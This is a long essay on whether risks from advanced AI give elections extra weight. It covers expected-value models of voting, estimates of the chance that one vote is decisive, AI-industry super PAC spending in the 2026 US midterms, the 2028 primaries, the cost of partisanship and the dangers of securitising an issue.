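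The factor also assumes that a wrong choice does as much harm as a right choice does good. If a wrong choice did twice as much harm, the factor would be $s - 2(1-s)$, or $3s-2$, and the voter would need to be more than two-thirds sure of being right to expect a net benefit.

The first and third premises are both part of $d$, which is large only if the period is dangerous and the winner can do something about it. The value of $k$ is close to 1 if the choices come during the term, but might be 0.2 if they come ten years later and the parties keep fighting over the policy.

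### The 2024 calculation

The volunteers who argued for Harris in 2024 did a calculation of this kind. They put the probability that AGI would arrive before 2032 at 25 per cent. If it did, they put the chance of an existential catastrophe before 2032 at 30 per cent under Harris and 35 per cent under Trump. A Harris victory would therefore reduce the risk by

$$0.25 \times (0.35 - 0.30) = 0.0125,$$

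or 1.25 percentage points. They doubled this to 2.5 points to allow for other effects, including nuclear war, engineered diseases, permanent dictatorship and the risk from AI after 2032.

In the formula, $p$ is 0.25, $d$ is 0.05, and both $k$ and $2s-1$ are 1. The five-point gap may already be an average that allows for doubt about its direction, so setting $2s-1$ to 1 isn't necessarily overconfident. For example, someone who thinks the true gap is ten points, and is 75 per cent sure which way it goes, would expect an average gap of five. Multiplying that five by $2s-1$ would count the same doubt twice.

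The value of $k$ is harder to defend. The eight years to 2032 cover roughly two presidential terms, and the volunteers counted the full effect for both. If half of the 25 per cent falls in the second term, and only half of the effect lasts into it, the 1.25 points become about 0.9.

The volunteers called these numbers rough and made up. One reader replied that the argument about AI depended heavily on the gap between 30 and 35 per cent, which seemed very shaky. The reader's own guesses might be 20 and 50 per cent, which would make the case for Harris overwhelming, but the reader knew so little about the subject that the two figures could easily be reversed. The same calculation with those guesses gives 7.5 points for Harris, or 7.5 points against her if they are reversed.

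A March 2024 survey, which the volunteers also cited, has the same problem. It asked 26 experts on AI safety and governance how much better the future would be if Biden, then the expected Democratic candidate, beat Trump. The mean answer was 25 per cent but the median was 9 per cent, so a few very high answers must have pulled up the mean.

We can judge the five-point gap by asking what would produce it. In the earlier example, the election had a 5 per cent chance of changing a decision about a dangerous model. That would produce a five-point gap only if the decision made the difference between certain survival and certain catastrophe. If the decision changed the risk by ten points, the election would need a 50 per cent chance of changing the decision to produce the same gap. The volunteers could answer that a president makes many decisions, and that a candidate's character affects all of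 them.

### What a vote costs

The volunteers also assumed that a donor could gain Harris one net vote in a swing state for $2,000. Experts they had consulted gave figures from about $1,000 to $2,500. At $2,000 a vote, $10 million would gain her 5,000 votes.

Polls showed Trump ahead by 1.7 points in Pennsylvania, and the volunteers modelled the result there as a bell curve centred on that lead. The area under the curve between a tie and a Trump lead of 4,999 votes gave the chance that 5,000 more votes would win Harris the state. They multiplied this by 35 per cent, their estimate of the chance that Pennsylvania would decide the election. They then reduced the figure because they expected three-quarters of the money to go to other swing states, where it would be less than half as effective.

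They concluded that $10 million had a 0.16 per cent chance of changing the result (range 0.11 to 0.46 per cent). Each vote would therefore have about a 1 in 3 million chance of changing it. Multiplying 0.16 per cent by the 2.5-point reduction in risk gives 0.004 percentage points, so $10 million would have a 1 in 25,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe.

To make this easier to judge, the volunteers applied the same rate to all the money committed to effective altruist causes, which they put at $26 billion, and got a 10 to 30 per cent reduction in existential risk. No spending on the election could achieve that, because by their estimate the whole election was worth 2.5 points. They acknowledged that a campaign could not absorb so much money, so the comparison gives only a price per unit of risk.

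Trump won Pennsylvania by about 120,000 votes. To win, Harris would also have needed Michigan and Wisconsin, which brings the total to about 230,000 votes, or $460 million at the volunteers' price of $2,000 a vote. This is consistent with their estimate that $10 million has a 0.16 per cent chance of changing the result, since a chance that small means the money would almost always make no difference.

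### The chance that one vote decides

A single vote for president changes the result only if the voter's state is otherwise tied and its electoral votes decide the election. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2012), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated both probabilities from state forecasts made a week before the 2008 election and multiplied them. They estimated the chance at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter.

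The chance that one vote decides a presidential election varies from election to election. For 2016, Gelman (2016) reported chances ranging from 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado to 1 in 5 million in Maine, and almost zero in safe states such as Oklahoma. For 2024, another effective altruist used Nate Silver's forecast, in which Harris won 47.7 per cent of 40,000 simulated elections. Improving her margin in Pennsylvania by one point, or about 68,000 votes, raised this to 49.6 per cent. Rounding the gain to two points and dividing it by 68,000 gives a chance of about 1 in 3.4 million per vote. The average across the seven swing states was about 1 in 6 million, half the chance that the volunteers' model implied.

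Some Harris supporters used a much higher figure, about 1 in 100,000, for the chance that a swing-state vote would decide the election. They based it on some recent elections decided by fewer than 100,000 votes, but most elections are not that close, and nobody knows beforehand which states will matter. In 2016, one leading forecast rated votes in New Mexico, Nevada and New Hampshire as the most valuable, but Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin decided the election.

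The philosopher Jason Brennan made the opposite error, putting the chance of casting the decisive vote at about 1 in $10^{2659}$ for an election the size of 2004's. His model assumes that every voter independently has, say, a 50.5 per cent chance of choosing candidate A. Among more than 100 million voters, chance differences cancel almost perfectly, so A's share lands within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50.5, and a tie is practically impossible. But in a real election nobody knows in advance whether the true figure is 50.5 or 49.8. Brennan wrote in *On the probability of being decisive* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012) that Gelman might be right, but that he had not seen Gelman explain where the other method failed.

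Toby Ord explains it in *Casting the decisive vote*, and also derives a lower limit from very little information. Suppose that $n$ other people vote, and that the less likely winner has a probability $u$ of winning. Draw a curve showing how likely each possible vote share is, and assume it has only one peak. On at least one side of the 50 per cent mark there is no peak, so the curve never falls as it approaches the middle. That side contains at least $u$ of the total probability, spread over $n/2$ possible results. The probability at the middle is lowest if the curve on that side is flat, so the chance $q$ of a decisive vote satisfies

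$$q \geq \frac{u}{n/2} = \frac{2u}{n}.$$

In an evenly matched election with $n$ voters, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is at least 1 in $n$. As an example of how close large elections can get, Ord cites the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where control of the upper house came down to a single vote among almost 2.5 million voters.

This limit applies to a single count, so in a presidential election it caps only the chance that a vote decides one state. Suppose the weaker candidate has a 40 per cent chance of winning a state with 7 million voters, and the state has a 30 per cent chance of deciding the election if its own vote is tied. The chance that one vote there decides the election is then at most about 1 in 29 million. A vote in California is much less likely to decide it, because the state is very unlikely to tie, and if it did, the Republican would almost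 certainly have won enough other states already.

A single vote can matter even though very close elections usually lead to recounts and lawsuits, because it slightly improves a candidate's chance of avoiding a recount or winning one. 80,000 Hours explains that these small improvements, added up over many possible margins, have the same expected effect as a vote that broke an exact tie.

### Two invented cases

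The inputs in this table come from no source. They represent two people who both take the argument seriously.

| | First invented case | Second invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Choices within the term's reach, $p$ | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Difference to the risk, $d$ | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Difference not undone, $k$ | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction judged rightly, $s$ | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Expected reduction in risk, $R$ | 0.15 percentage points | 0.001 percentage points |

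The first person's result is 150 times the second's, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 10. The two people's values differ by a factor of 3 for $p$, 10 for $d$, 2.5 for $k$ and 2 for $2s-1$, which multiply to 150. Even the first person's result is only about a seventeenth of the volunteers' 2.5 points, mostly because that person allows for later reversal and for backing the wrong candidate.

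A vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election reduces the probability of catastrophe by 1.5 in 10 billion in the first case and by 1 in a trillion in the second. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the vote saves an average of 1.2 lives in the first case and 0.008 in the second.

### Comparison with ordinary stakes

Economists usually measure the ordinary stakes of an election by how much better off each citizen would be under the better candidate. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, explain why a vote can be worthwhile even in a huge electorate. In a larger electorate, each vote is less likely to decide the result, but more people benefit if it does, and these two effects roughly cancel.

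In their example, the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, a third of the population votes, and everyone expects the margin to be within six points either way. The chance of a decisive vote among $n$ voters is then about $1/(0.12n)$, and the total benefit is $10 \times 3n$ dollars. The expected benefit of one vote is therefore about $250, whatever the value of $n$. A voter who cares about other people's welfare a tenth as much as their own should vote if it costs them less than $25 in time and trouble.

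Brennan assumed that one candidate was worth $33 billion more to society than the other, and still found that a vote was worth practically nothing. In *Utilitarianism and voting*, the philosopher Zach Barnett keeps the $33 billion figure but uses a realistic estimate of the chance that one vote decides the election, and finds that a vote is worth at least $187.

Some much larger figures measure the money a vote redirects, not the good it does. 80,000 Hours multiplies four years of federal spending, $17.5 trillion, by a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election and gets $1.75 million. An article in UnHerd, a British online magazine, assumes that the choice of president affects 5 per cent of spending, which makes a Pennsylvania vote worth about $120,000. If that $120,000 did 10 per cent more good in its new use, the gain would be $12,000.

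*Why it can be rational to vote* (Gelman, 2012) uses a hypothetical benefit of $50 for each of 300 million Americans, or $15 billion, which is a convenient figure for comparison. The table compares it with invented cases and with an example from 80,000 Hours, in which the chance of nuclear war over four years is 1 in 500 under one candidate and 1 in 1,000 under the other. Following that example, the table values each American life at $1 million and assumes that a nuclear war would kill 80 per cent of Americans. It also assumes that an existential catastrophe would kill all Americans, and it leaves out foreigners and future people.

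| Expected benefit of one vote | 1 in 10 million chance | 1 in 60 million chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stakes, $50 per American | $1,500 | $250 |
| Nuclear war example | $24,000 | $4,000 |
| First invented case | $45,000 | $7,500 |
| Second invented case | $300 | $50 |

The transition adds 30 times the ordinary stakes in the first case and a fifth of the ordinary stakes in the second. Someone who agreed with the second person would have little reason to treat the election differently because of AI.

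Candidates in any election since 1945 could have differed over nuclear war as much as those in the nuclear example. If they did, the ordinary stakes would already be about $25,500 a vote, and the first case would less than triple them. People who say that AI makes an election far more important than past ones may be forgetting the nuclear stakes of those past elections.

The results also depend on the value placed on a life. The American government will spend about $7 million to save one, according to 80,000 Hours. At that value, the second case rises to $2,100 and exceeds the $50 benefit. If a life is again valued at $1 million, a donor who pays $2,000 for a vote with a 1 in 3 million chance of deciding the election buys $150,000 of expected benefit from the transition in the first case and $1,000 in the second.

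### Shrinking an uncertain estimate

The reader who doubted the five-point gap can discount it in a principled way, using a statistical method called shrinkage. One should adjust an uncertain estimate towards what one would have expected before making it, and adjust it further the less reliable it is.

Suppose that, before looking at the candidates, a voter thinks either one is equally likely to be safer. The true gap in risk between two candidates follows a bell curve centred on zero with a typical size of $\tau$ points. The voter then estimates the gap, with a typical error of $\sigma$ points. The revised estimate is

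$$\text{revised gap} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \times \text{estimated gap}.$$

The next table applies this to an estimate of five points, using invented values of $\tau$ and $\sigma$. The last column gives the probability that the candidate who seems safer is actually safer.

| Typical true gap, $\tau$ | Typical error, $\sigma$ | Revised gap | Probability of being right, $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
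| 0.5 points | 5 points | 0.05 points | 54% |
| 0.5 points | 1 point | 1 point | 99% |
| 5 points | 5 points | 2.5 points | 76% |

A guess with a typical error of five points shrinks almost to zero if real gaps are usually half a point, but only by half if they are usually five points. Someone who thinks AI makes this election unlike earlier ones will choose a larger $\tau$, so the result still depends on whether the period is exceptional. The revised gap already allows for being wrong about direction, so it replaces $d \times (2s-1)$ in the formula.

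Donors who compare many causes and choose the one with the highest estimate need to shrink that estimate further, because it is more likely than the others to be a large overestimate.

### Very small chances and very large futures

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought the exact chance of a decisive vote did not matter, because anything below 1 in 10,000 is practically zero. Gelman (2024) disagrees in *A new argument for estimating the probability*, because a decision-maker has to multiply the chance by a very large benefit. With $15 billion at stake, a 1 in a million chance is worth $15,000 and a 1 in a billion chance is worth $15.

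There is good evidence that a single vote has a small chance of deciding an election. Edlin and colleagues count more than 500 congressional elections in the past century with margins of fewer than 1,000 votes. Small chances also add up across voters. If every supporter of a candidate ignored a 1 in 10 million chance and stayed home, the candidate would lose.

The small estimates of $d$ are not based on a record of this kind. If the risk from AI does not depend on who is president, the number of people who vote will not change that. Someone who estimates $d$ at 0.005 is expressing their own uncertainty, and another careful person might say 0.00005.

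This matters much more once the estimate includes future generations. Barnett says that utilitarians, who want to promote everyone's well-being as much as possible, should count them. MacAskill's figure of a billion people per century for a billion years comes to $10^{16}$ people. If that many lives are at stake and a vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, it saves an average of 1.5 million lives in the first invented case and 10,000 in the second. Even if the second result were a million times too high, the vote would still save an average of a hundredth of a life, slightly more than in the original estimate, which counted only people alive today.

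At this scale the inputs hardly affect the decision, which is a good reason to distrust the method. A voter in 1924 could have used the same arithmetic to show that choosing between Coolidge and Davis mattered more than anything else in life. A future that long is also likely only if existential risk later falls steeply, as Thorstad's model showed. And the answer would depend on whether $s$ was 0.501 or 0.499, but nobody can estimate $s$ that precisely.

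A defender can reply that the future may really be that large, and that an inconvenient answer does not make a calculation wrong. Counting only present deaths would also give almost no weight to a permanent dictatorship, which might kill few people now living. But anyone who includes future people in the case for extra weight should include them in the ordinary stakes too, since climate policy and the choice of judges also affect them.

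A voter who distrusts very large numbers can still use the formula by counting only people alive today. The first case is then strong and the second is weak, so the disagreement is about the inputs.

### Which input to study

The formula multiplies its four factors, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. For someone deciding how much money or time to give, the most useful input to study is the one with the most uncertainty relative to its size, provided they can learn something about it. Between the two invented cases, that input is $d$. The uncertainty in $p$ may be just as large, since under Halstead's forecast, moving the decisive choices by three years changed the present term's chance by a factor of twelve.

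The chance of casting a decisive vote is much better known than how much good the vote would do. The effective altruist who used Silver's forecast would have been surprised if their estimate of that chance in Pennsylvania was off by more than a factor of five. But they thought their estimates of what was good for the world could be off by a factor of a hundred, and might even favour the wrong candidate.

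Anyone deciding only which candidate to support should study $s$, because $p$, $d$ and $k$ don't affect which candidate is better. Improving $s$ also helps most when $s$ is near 0.5. Raising it from 0.55 to 0.6 doubles $2s-1$, from 0.1 to 0.2, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 increases $2s-1$ by only an eighth.

We might expect $s$ to be low, because one vote can change the result only when about half the other voters disagree with it, and many of them have also thought about their choice. 80,000 Hours replies that most voters know little about politics, and many are not trying to choose what is best for the world. Shortly before the 2014 congressional elections, only 38 per cent of Americans knew which party controlled the House of Representatives. A voter who looks up basic facts should therefore do better than average.

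That edge is probably smaller on AI, since even specialists disagree about what would make the transition safer. Political commitment does not guarantee good judgement either. Barnett cites research by the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that the people most active in politics are, on average, the least able to explain the other side's reasoning. They are also the most likely to calculate what an election is worth, so they should be cautious about putting their own $s$ much above 0.5.

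## Choose what to do with the extra weight

A person who thinks AI gives an election extra weight still has to decide what to do about it. Voting takes most people an hour or two, so even a little extra weight is reason enough to vote and to find out beforehand where the candidates stand. Money and months of work are scarcer. That person could spend them on a general election, on a primary (in which a party's voters choose its candidate), on persuading candidates of both parties, or on establishing rules that will outlast whoever wins.

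An effort is worth more if it can change what happens with AI, if few other people are already making it, and if it is unlikely to backfire.

| Use of effort | What it can change | Crowding | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The result, with a very small probability | Heavy, but a vote costs little | The voter picks the worse candidate |
| General elections | Which party's candidate takes office | Very heavy | The cause becomes one party's property |
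| Primaries | What a party's candidate believes about AI | Light in most races, extreme in a few | Attacks make the target famous, or the money becomes the issue |
| Persuading both parties' candidates | What the winner thinks and whom the winner hires | Light on AI, though every lobby wants a hearing | Candidates borrow the words and nothing else |
| Lasting rules | What every later government inherits | Light | A mistake becomes hard to remove |

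The 2026 US congressional midterms were the first large test of spending on primaries and general elections to influence AI policy.

### The two networks and the Bores primary

Most of the money came through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with a candidate. Two networks dominated. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. Its supporters argue that differing state laws would hold back American companies. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), the network's main donors were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $25 million with his wife.

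Public First, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, wants stronger safeguards. Scripps News (2026) reported that Public First's nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, compared with $125 million for Leading the Future. Sledge (2026) points out in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave on the condition that its money not be spent on elections. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, and people with a financial interest in AI fund both networks.

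Their biggest fight came in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In total, outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race, the most expensive House primary of the year. With 85 per cent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher led Bores by 39.1 per cent to 35, according to HR NEWS (2026).

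Leading the Future could claim a victory, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district would have had a fairly similar representative on this issue either way. Lasher also had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg that spent $10 million. Any of these could account for a four-point margin. The network may have cared less about the seat than about legislators elsewhere, who would see what happened to someone who wrote an AI law.

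If so, it is unclear what lesson they took. Many observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by letting him run as an enemy of the AI industry. After the race, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI's employees, NDTV Profit reported, and Leading the Future's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again.

Something similar happened to the other side of the argument in 2022. A super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon to prevent pandemics. Flynn's opponents made the money an issue, and he finished a distant second in the Democratic primary.

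### The retreat from contested races

Both networks largely stopped spending after June. Sledge found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, two-fifths of it on Bores. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. By 26 October, eight days before the vote, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general elections and still held $34 million in cash.

Sledge's sources think the industry had discovered how much the public disliked data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future's stated reason was that primaries were a better place to make candidates known and shape their views on AI. Both explanations are probably partly true. Unpopularity alone would not explain why Public First also retreated, since most voters agreed with its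 message.

The largest exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7, in a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier.

### Why the totals differ

Totals for AI election spending vary widely, mostly because people counted different things. In the summer, WYSU (2026) used a count by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money. Sataua used Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. NDTV Profit gave separate figures for the two networks and took Public First's figure from the group itself. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combined AI spending with cryptocurrency spending.

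| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $43.3 million | AI super PACs in congressional races, to mid-2026 | WYSU |
| $50.7 million | The two networks, primaries only | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign | Sataua |
| $117 million | Leading the Future (at least $54 million) plus Public First (more than $63 million) | NDTV Profit, added together |
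| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency | White |

The largest total, $245 million, is the sum of $166 million spent by Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, and $79 million for AI.

The gap between $79 million and $117 million is harder to explain. UA.News put Leading the Future's primary spending at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million of Sledge's $50.7 million for Public First. Public First's general election spending up to 26 October adds only $1.1 million. So about $24 million of the $63 million that Public First claims appears as direct spending on congressional candidates. Much of the rest probably went on advertising by its nonprofit arm, transfers to other committees and other costs that such counts leave out. Leading the Future's total similarly includes spending on state races, including more than $2 million for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida.

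Counts for single races differ too. White put the total for Graham at nearly $4.1 million, Sataua put it at $4.8 million, and Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put it at $4.5 million a few days before the vote. Super PACs file new reports until the end, and reporters disagree about which committees belong to the AI industry. Sataua found $259,574 for one Florida Democrat, where CNBC had reported $310,000. These differences are too small to affect any argument about whether the money worked.

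Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) described safety groups in July as far behind the industry in fundraising. This can be true despite Public First's higher spending, because Public First had just spent heavily on Bores while Leading the Future was saving.

### Why a win rate proves little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit reported the results, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, and ten won. On these figures, Leading the Future's cause looks like the better investment, even though it is less popular.

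But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of the 48 already had a 95 per cent chance of winning and the other eight had an even chance. The expected number of wins is then

$$40 \times 0.95 + 8 \times 0.5 = 42,$$

even if the money had no effect at all. White has described how cryptocurrency groups use this strategy to reward loyalty and improve their record. In 2024, 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed by one such group had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning to begin with.

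White's *Election results* tracker covers AI and cryptocurrency money in the primaries for 88 seats. The spenders got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 per cent, but 28 per cent of the money went to losing sides.

A losing record is no better evidence. White found that the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, and that $74.7 million had gone toward losing candidates. About $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race, so we can learn almost nothing about AI from the total. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and in 2026 voters were also angry about prices and a war with Iran. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, a Republican super PAC with no special interest in AI spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its main races.

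The table gives seven contested races in which one or both networks had spent money, in some cases only in the primary.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | For the Republican | | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st district | For the Republican | | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | For the Republican | | Democrat |
| Florida, 25th district | For the Democrat | For the Republican | Democrat |
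| Colorado, 8th district | | Against the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd district | | For the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | | For the Republican | Republican |

Party explains these results much better than AI money does. Democrats won all six of the races they ran in, whichever network had helped. In Nebraska, where no Democrat ran, the Republican beat an independent. In Florida, the candidate backed by the light-regulation network beat the one backed by the safety network because he was the Democrat in a Democratic year.

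To measure the effect of the money, a researcher would need to compare similar candidates who did and didn't receive it, or rely on something close to chance, as studies of narrow elections do. They would also need to look at what the winners did afterwards. Donalds took the money and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

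Leading the Future may still get the outcome it wants. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a lobby that wants no new rules only has to win over a minority of senators. If Congress passes nothing, nobody will be able to tell whether the group's spending was the reason.

### What the exit polls measured

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. In a separate exit poll, reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half called data centres a major factor in their vote. Most Republicans did not want one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

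Those answers show that voters dislike data centres, but not that the issue changed many votes. In the NBC poll, 39 per cent of respondents chose the economy as the country's most important issue and 33 per cent chose the state of democracy, according to *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026), an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. AI was not among the six options, so the poll could not show how many voters would have put it first. The economy and democracy also ranked highest in the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

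Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of concern about the transition. People object to them because of electricity bills, water and noise. A government could satisfy most of these voters by moving the buildings somewhere else, and AI would develop just as fast.

### The case for the 2028 primaries

Seth Herd, who works on AI safety, thinks that effort should go into the next presidential primaries. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, he expects the public's dislike of AI to grow as people lose jobs and see more accidents. He argues that once both nominees are promising caution, voters will have no easy way to tell who means it, so they need to pick out the sincere candidates in the primaries, which will be open in both parties in 2028. Herd advises electing a president who shares these concerns, "from either party".

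The midterms support the first half of this. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio welcomed data centres when he was lieutenant governor, but by 2026 he was sponsoring a bill to protect households from paying for the centres' electricity. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate, used his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. Carson said in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) that AI safety would be a test for politicians of both parties in 2028. As more politicians say such things, it becomes harder to tell from their words what they would do in office.

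The reader who doubted that AI would decide many primary votes cited a poll in which 7 per cent of voters named immigration as their top issue and AI did not appear on the list. About half saw no difference between the parties on AI or did not care. Herd conceded that he should have made his claim conditional on AI becoming more prominent. But he pointed out that voters' top concerns are scattered, so AI could match immigration as a top issue without persuading many people. That might be enough to change what candidates say and whom they hire, and he thinks people tend to come to believe what they repeat in public.

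Low prominence also has an advantage that neither of them mentions. When few voters care about a question, a candidate can change position on it without losing many supporters, so the candidate may listen to a small group of informed donors and volunteers whom they would ignore on abortion or taxes.

Another objection is that no likely winner shares the worry. A second reader went through the leading contenders, using odds from a prediction market:

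- JD Vance (22 per cent) has read *AI 2027* and expects AI to matter enormously, but has tended to dismiss safety concerns.
- Marco Rubio (13 per cent) has said almost nothing about AI, though his record on China suggests that he would favour strict controls on chip exports.
- Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (13 per cent) has proposed halting data centre construction, but regards AI itself as a bubble.
- Ossoff (11 per cent) has pressed for compulsory screening of DNA orders, to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons.
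- Gavin Newsom (9 per cent) signed California's SB 53 after vetoing a stronger bill.

These are one person's summaries, and the candidates might describe themselves differently. The same person put the chance of a little-known candidate winning at under 20 per cent, so Herd's hope of recruiting a new candidate looks optimistic. Persuading the current front-runners is more promising. Rubio has few public commitments on AI to abandon, and two years is long enough for any of the five to learn more.

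Working in both parties makes the effort less dependent on who wins the general election. Suppose that a campaign can raise the chance of a party nominating a seriously concerned candidate by $\delta$, and that the party has a probability $w$ of winning the presidency. Working in that party alone raises the chance of a concerned president by $w\delta$. If the campaign can do the same in the other party, the total is

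$$w\delta + (1-w)\delta = \delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 2 percentage points and $w$ at one half, working in one party yields a gain of 1 percentage point, and working in both yields 2. Working in both costs twice as much, so the average return per dollar is the same. But the first efforts in each party are probably the most productive, and a campaign that works in both will have some allies in government whichever party wins.

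Electing a president who is concerned about AI could increase the danger of a coup, because someone elected to control AI companies will gain power over the technology that might make one possible. Herd accepts this worry but replies that governments will notice AI's potential anyway, which makes it more important to choose someone trustworthy. That reply is fair only if campaigners check whether candidates are willing to accept limits, rather than supporting anyone who sounds frightened enough.

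### The price of taking a side

American climate politics shows what can happen when a cause becomes attached to a party. In 2008 the Republican Newt Gingrich and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi appeared together in a television advertisement calling for action on climate change. Three years later, while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, Gingrich called his appearance the dumbest thing he had done in years. Once Republican politicians saw climate action as a Democratic cause, supporting it could end their careers. Environmental campaigners were only partly responsible for this shift, since fossil fuel companies and rising partisanship also played a role.

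AI may be going the same way. Rouhandeh reported that Newsweek had scored members of Congress from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, though the results on AI as a whole were mixed. Groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. After the vote, Democrats in Congress promised subpoenas for technology executives. A Republican who had been open to regulating AI might now see regulation as a Democratic weapon.

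The contrary view is that staying out leaves elections to one's opponents. If only one side can punish legislators, they will avoid offending it, and they will meet politely with a cause that has no money or votes behind it but do little for it. Some Republican strategists drew this lesson from their defeat. The lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the Republican message about beating China had turned voters off. On this account, losing made Republicans more willing to listen.

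Public First, however, has tried to take part in elections without joining either party. It supported both Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced legislation on testing AI for nuclear risks, and Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. How much a campaign is hurt by losing one party's support also depends on what it wants. If it needs only an executive order, the support of the president's party can be enough, though the next president can revoke the order. A federal law usually needs the votes of 60 senators, and neither party is likely to have that many on its own.

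Robin Hanson suggested a way around the problem in a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias, *Policy Tug-O-War*. He compared politics to a tug-of-war between two crowds. One more person on either end makes almost no difference, and has little reason to feel sure they know better than the thousands at the other end. But someone who pulls the rope sideways, by working on a policy question the two sides aren't fighting over, meets little resistance. Few people have thought about such questions, so a person who studies one also has a better chance of finding a real improvement.

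For AI, this favours measures such as accident reporting, screening of DNA orders, independent checks for hidden loyalties in military systems, and a government staff able to test new models. These measures would be useful under a president of either party, and they may last longer than better-known ones if Freitas-Groff's finding about little-noticed referendums also applies to them. They are also cheap. A million dollars, just over 1 per cent of AI super PAC spending in 2026, could pay several specialists for a year.

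Hanson's advice has limits. If the decisive question is whether to slow AI development at all, it will become contested, because too much money depends on the answer. A technical rule can also quickly become a partisan issue when a donor notices it. Measures that attract little opposition get little scrutiny too, so a bad one may last as long as a good one. Requiring legislators to review each measure by a set date would reduce that risk.

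### When the stakes seem to excuse anything

The more weight people give an election, the easier it becomes to justify lying, cheating or ignoring a court to win it. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this process securitisation. Someone with authority declares that something people value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its existence and that normal procedures are too slow. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take measures that the audience would otherwise have resisted, such as secrecy, detention or rule by decree.

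Buzan and his colleagues asked what follows when people treat an issue as a matter of survival, whether or not the threat is real. They generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, where opponents can argue back. In 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, into camps. The war was real, but a federal commission later found that military necessity had not justified the camps. Emergencies can also outlast their causes. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

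AI suits this process because the claimed threat is to everybody and the deadline is always close. The 2026 order against Anthropic's models shared some of these features because officials, citing national security, acted before any court could review the order. They may have been right about the danger, but outsiders had to take much of that on trust.

Critics of longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, think it makes such reasoning worse. Torres, who wrote the 2016 Salon essay on the most important election in history, has since turned against the movement, and argued in the magazine Aeon in 2021 that people who compare present suffering with trillions of future lives can justify almost anything to themselves. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, warned the same year that visions of a glorious future had helped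 excuse the crimes of Soviet communism.

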